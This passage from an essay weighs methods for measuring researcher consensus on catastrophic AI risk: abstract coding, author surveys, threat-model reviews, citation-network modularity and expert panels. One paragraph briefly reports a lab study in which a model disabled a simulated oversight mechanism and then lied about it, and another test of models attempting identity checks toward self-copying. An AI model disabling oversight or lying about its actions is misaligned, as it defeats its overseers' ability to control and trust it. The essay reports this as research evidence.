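The last row uses the proportion from Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, whose language model coded 26% of stances as conditional. If coders excluded those papers instead of classing them as uncertain, the rate would return to 98% (125 out of 128). A single codebook rule on how to classify conditional papers could therefore change the result by 24 percentage points.

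### How few papers decide the result

With no rejections, the baseline rate would be 100%. If one sceptical research group placed 14 more papers at these conferences over eight years, the baseline rate would fall from 98% to 91%. In the climate study, 14 more rejections would have lowered the rate by about a third of a percentage point.

Coding a sample wouldn't work. A random sample of 11,944 papers, the size of the climate corpus, would contain about 36 papers with a position. It would have a 49% chance of missing all three rejections, and the researchers would then report unanimous agreement. A sample of 1,000 would contain about three papers with a position, too few to calculate a meaningful percentage.

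Coding errors would matter even more, because so many silent papers could be misread. If coders mistook one silent paper in a thousand for a rejection, they would add 56 rejections and the rate would fall from 98% to 74%. The same number of false endorsements would raise it by only half a percentage point. No study has shown that people or language models can code positions on catastrophic risk that accurately, so a team would have to check every apparent rejection by hand. That is feasible for a few dozen papers, but it would not find rejections that the coders had missed.

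The work would also be slow without language models. If two people each spent two minutes on every abstract, they would need about 3,700 hours in total, or 22 hours for each paper that takes a position. A team could learn more in that time with a different design.

### Asking a random sample of authors

The most direct alternative is to ask the authors. AI Impacts already surveys them, but only 15% of those it reached in 2023 responded. A smaller survey with a higher response rate would be more informative. Suppose a team picked 500 authors at random and persuaded 350 (70%) to answer, and half of those were concerned. The margin of sampling error would be about five percentage points. Depending on the views of the 150 who didn't answer, the share of the 500 who were concerned could be anywhere from 35% to 65%. With a 15% response rate, almost any share would be possible.

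This need not cost more than the existing surveys. AI Impacts offered each of its 2,778 respondents $50, or about $139,000 in total. Paying 350 people $200 each would cost $70,000, though the team would also need staff to phone people who ignored the emails. It is unknown whether $200 and a phone call would produce a 70% response rate.

The team should draw names from a list that includes each author once. If it drew papers instead, someone with twenty papers would be twenty times as likely to be chosen as someone with one. It should also ask about each version of the claim separately.

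A conference could make recruitment easier. Bommasani (2025), in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, proposes that NeurIPS hold debates on questions that divide researchers and survey them before and after the conference. NeurIPS already ran experiments on the consistency of peer review in 2014 and 2021 and has surveyed its community about demographics and the use of language models. A survey before the conference would better measure existing opinion. One taken afterwards would show whether the debate had changed anyone's mind, but people who attend a debate on AI risk may differ from other conference attendees.

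A survey would also reach researchers who never write about the risk, including sceptics who consider it a waste of time. Its main weakness is that people who have hardly thought about the question can still answer it. The team could ask respondents how familiar they are with the main arguments and report the results by level of familiarity, or give everyone a short summary of both sides first. A summary would produce more considered answers, but its wording could influence them.

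### Reading only papers that argue about the risk

Coders could also skip the tens of thousands of papers on other subjects and read in full the few hundred that contain arguments about catastrophe. These would include position papers, philosophical articles and papers that develop a threat model, a step-by-step account of how AI could lead to a disaster. If two people each read 300 papers at an hour per paper, the reading would take 600 hours in total, about a sixth of the time needed for all the abstracts.

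The Existential Risk Observatory, MIT FutureTech and the Future of Life Institute have begun a similar study, *Solving the Right Problem*, which is a systematic review of existential threat models. It is the first stage of a project that aims to bring researchers closer to consensus on how AI could cause a catastrophe. The team searched academic databases and the Alignment Forum, a website for technical safety research, and asked researchers to suggest anything it had missed. It was still collecting documents in May 2026.

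The review excludes documents that only cite someone else's threat model and those that propose a remedy while taking the danger for granted. A paper proposing a jailbreak defence therefore wouldn't qualify, even if it opens with an alarming claim. These exclusions remove most of the doubtful implied endorsements that would otherwise dominate a count.

The same criteria could also exclude critics. A document qualifies only if it proposes or substantially develops a threat model or a way of classifying threat models, and a philosopher's paper arguing that none of the existing threat models works may do neither. Asking active researchers for suggestions could add to the imbalance if they mostly recommend work by people they agree with. The team could correct for this by searching for papers that cite and dispute each threat model.

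An endorsement rate from such a corpus would mean very little, because researchers who write at length about how AI could escape human control presumably think it could happen. The review would be more useful for finding out which threat models researchers have examined closely, which have met serious objections, and whether anyone has answered those objections. Twenty papers that relied on the same disputed step would count as twenty endorsements, even though they shared one argument with the same weak point.

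### Coding reasons instead of verdicts

Coders could record why authors reach their conclusions as well as what they conclude. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) offer a ready-made scheme in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment of the evidence by an international group of experts. They trace disagreement about loss of control to three questions: whether AI systems will become capable of undermining human control, whether they will tend to use that ability, and whether people will deploy them where they have the opportunity. As a formula,

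P(loss of control) = P(capability) × P(tendency, given capability) × P(opportunity, given both).

Suppose one researcher puts these probabilities at 90%, 20% and 50%, and another puts them at 20%, 90% and 50%. Both arrive at 9%, and a coder who recorded only verdicts would treat them as agreeing. But if new results convinced them both that AI systems will certainly become capable enough, the first researcher's estimate would rise to 10% and the second's to 45%. Recording the reasons would show which evidence could change each researcher's mind.

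A scheme for coding reasons would also use papers that take no position. Bengio and colleagues describe a laboratory study in which a model, told to achieve a goal "at all costs", disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then made false statements about what it had done. In another test, models couldn't reliably pass the identity checks needed to rent computing power, a step towards copying themselves. Both papers would probably count as taking no position under a codebook for the seriousness claim. Under the scheme for reasons, the oversight study would be evidence mainly about tendency, and the identity-check test about capability.

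Coders would still need to avoid reading too much into such results. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends tracking abilities that AI systems would need before a loss of control could occur, such as copying themselves or resisting shutdown. It treats recent results as evidence about these separate abilities, not as proof that current systems could escape human control altogether.

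Each reason would also need a date, because arguments about capability become outdated quickly. Bengio and colleagues used evidence published before December 2025 and wrote that AI agents couldn't yet operate autonomously for long periods. In July 2026, a United Nations body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), cited a study finding that the length of certain software tasks that leading systems can complete has been doubling every four to seven months. This doesn't show that agents could sustain a plan to escape human control, but it weakens objections based on how briefly agents can work alone, and would affect objections about monitoring less.

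Recording reasons would take longer than recording verdicts, and coders would probably agree less often. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's model needed 94 codes for 163 papers. Authors may also publish the reasons they expect reviewers to accept and leave out the ones that convinced them. The result would describe the published arguments but not estimate how many researchers accept each one.

### Watching whether citation networks merge

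Researchers can look for agreement by studying which papers cite each other, without interpreting what any paper says. Shwed and Bearman (2010) did this in *The temporal structure of scientific consensus formation*. They borrowed the idea of a "black box" from the sociologist Bruno Latour, who held that a scientific claim becomes a fact when researchers use it without reopening the question. While scientists still disagree, their papers may form separate groups that mostly cite their own members. Shwed and Bearman found that as consensus forms, these divisions matter less to the structure of the citation network.

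The researchers first examined six claims that scientists now regard as settled, according to a project summary on Grantome, a website that lists research grants. These included the findings that smoking causes cancer and that coffee doesn't. They then applied the method to two questions they treated as contested at the time: whether mobile phones cause cancer and whether the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine is linked to autism.

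The usual measure of division in a network is modularity:

Q = share of links within groups − share expected by chance.

Modularity here is the share of citations that stay within a group minus the share expected by chance, which is 50% for two groups of equal size. If 90% stay within a group, modularity is 0.4, and if 60% do, it is 0.1. The same subtraction applied to Roytburg and Miller's figures for co-authors in AI safety and ethics gives about 0.32 (83.1% minus 51%). A researcher studying citations would calculate modularity for each year and check whether it fell. The data are mostly free, and one person could probably do the work in a few weeks.

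*Symmetry Is Beautiful* (Shwed and Bearman, 2012) describes three kinds of development, so the pattern isn't always a simple merger. Climate research followed a spiral, in which answers quickly led to new questions. 1950s research on smoking kept returning to old questions. Research on autism and vaccines stayed flat, because scientists were responding to irrelevant criticism from outside the field.

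Shwed and Bearman wrote that article in reply to Bruggeman, Traag and Uitermark, who argued that the method has little value unless it separates approving citations from hostile ones. The objection matters for AI, where a safety paper might cite an ethics paper only to dispute it. Negative citations are also fairly common in the dispute over climate change, according to *Discrepancy in scientific authority and media visibility of climate change scientists*. Shwed and Bearman replied that their critics had misunderstood the role of groups in the method, and that having someone judge whether each citation was approving would bring back the bias they had set out to avoid. A language model could now sort citations cheaply, but its judgements would need the same checks as any other coding.

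Modularity can also change for reasons unrelated to agreement. *Mapping Interdisciplinary Fields* traces it in two HIV/AIDS journals from 1988 to 2008. It rose overall but fell sharply in both journals after they began to label articles by discipline in the late 1990s. Labels may change which papers researchers notice, but they are unlikely to settle a scientific dispute. The AI safety citation network could likewise become more modular just because interpretability and jailbreak researchers have less reason to cite each other.

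Even a clear merger wouldn't show what researchers had agreed on. Researchers came to agree that coffee doesn't cause cancer and that smoking does, so someone would still have to read the papers to learn which side had prevailed. The safety literature is also too young to show a long trend. A citation study would be easy to add to a survey, but it couldn't replace one.

### Expert assessment on the model of the climate panel

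Climate policy relies on the IPCC's assessments much more than on counts of abstracts. Bommasani describes how the panel reaches agreement. Governments and organisations nominate experts, and a bureau selects authors for their expertise while balancing regions, institutions and disciplines. The authors discuss the evidence over several years and try to reach agreement through argument rather than voting. Where they can't agree, they use standard terms for uncertainty, each with a set range of probabilities, and may describe competing interpretations. Governments edit the summary line by line, but the scientists can veto changes that misrepresent the science.

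Bommasani wants NeurIPS to organise a similar process for AI policy. The conference drew more than 16,000 people in person in 2024 and has a stronger scientific reputation than the international AI summits, which depend on politics. At the 2023 summit, US vice president Kamala Harris spoke of "threats to humanity as a whole"; in 2025 her successor, J.D. Vance, said he was not there "to talk about AI safety". Besides the debates and surveys, Bommasani suggests a permanent working group and a special track for papers that try to resolve disagreements. NeurIPS could test these cheaply before deciding whether to continue.

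Bommasani expects some researchers to object that NeurIPS should stay out of policy, or that they disagree too much to reach consensus. Bommasani replies that climate scientists also disagreed strongly at first, and that opponents can still agree on how to measure what divides them. A harder problem is that NeurIPS depends heavily on funding from the AI industry, which has an interest in the outcome. Bommasani thinks conflict-of-interest rules can manage this, but readers might reasonably distrust a reassuring conclusion from a conference that AI companies help fund.

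The proposal also suits narrower questions better than it suits this one. Bommasani's two examples are which tests of AI models to trust and how to decide which models a law should cover. Researchers could settle both without agreeing on the probability of catastrophe. Bommasani acknowledges that the search for consensus can lead the IPCC to play down extreme outcomes, and that AI experts disagree most about extreme risks. A panel that published only what everyone accepted might therefore have little to report about catastrophe.

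The International AI Safety Report, which Bommasani helped to write, is the nearest existing example. World leaders commissioned it at the 2023 summit, and Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, chairs it. More than 100 experts, including nominees of over 30 countries and international organisations, contributed to the latest edition, published in February 2026. Its senior advisers include Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, who have warned of catastrophe, and Arvind Narayanan, who is sceptical of predictions about superintelligence. Besides peer-reviewed papers, the writers can use company documents and criticism that a count of conference papers would miss.

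On loss of control, the report describes expert opinion as one that "varies greatly". Some experts consider even human extinction plausible, while others think AI systems will never gain the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. The report gives no percentage for either side, and its disclaimer says the text doesn't necessarily represent the views of any contributor. It is therefore good evidence that informed people disagree and a useful guide to their reasons, but it doesn't measure how many hold each view.

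If this report were in the corpus, coders would probably label it "no position", because it mainly describes other people's views, or "uncertain". Although more than a hundred experts wrote this careful account of a disagreement, it would affect the endorsement rate less than one conference paper with a sentence about urgent danger.

Bommasani wrote the proposal before the United Nations formed its Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which has a mandate to document both scientific consensus and disagreement. In its first report, the panel warns that the gap between AI's abilities and the methods for managing its risks "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". The report represents a "broad consensus" of the 40 members, who don't have to endorse every point. By using "may", the members claim only that a catastrophe is possible, although they also describe many current harms and call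 for better governance.

The two assessments are not independent. Bengio co-chairs the UN panel, and two other panel members, Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf, were senior advisers to the International AI Safety Report. Agreement between the two documents is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between separate groups would be.

The International AI Safety Report takes many months and a dedicated staff to produce, and new results can make parts of it out of date within a year. Its organisers and the UN panel could each add a measurement with little extra work by asking their experts for anonymous probabilities and publishing the full range with the experts' reasons. Governments and organisers choose these experts, so the answers couldn't replace a random sample of researchers. They would at least put numbers on "varies greatly", and repeating the question each year would show whether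 the range was narrowing. The UN panel's next annual report is due before a meeting of governments in New York in May 2027, according to the web page for the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report*.
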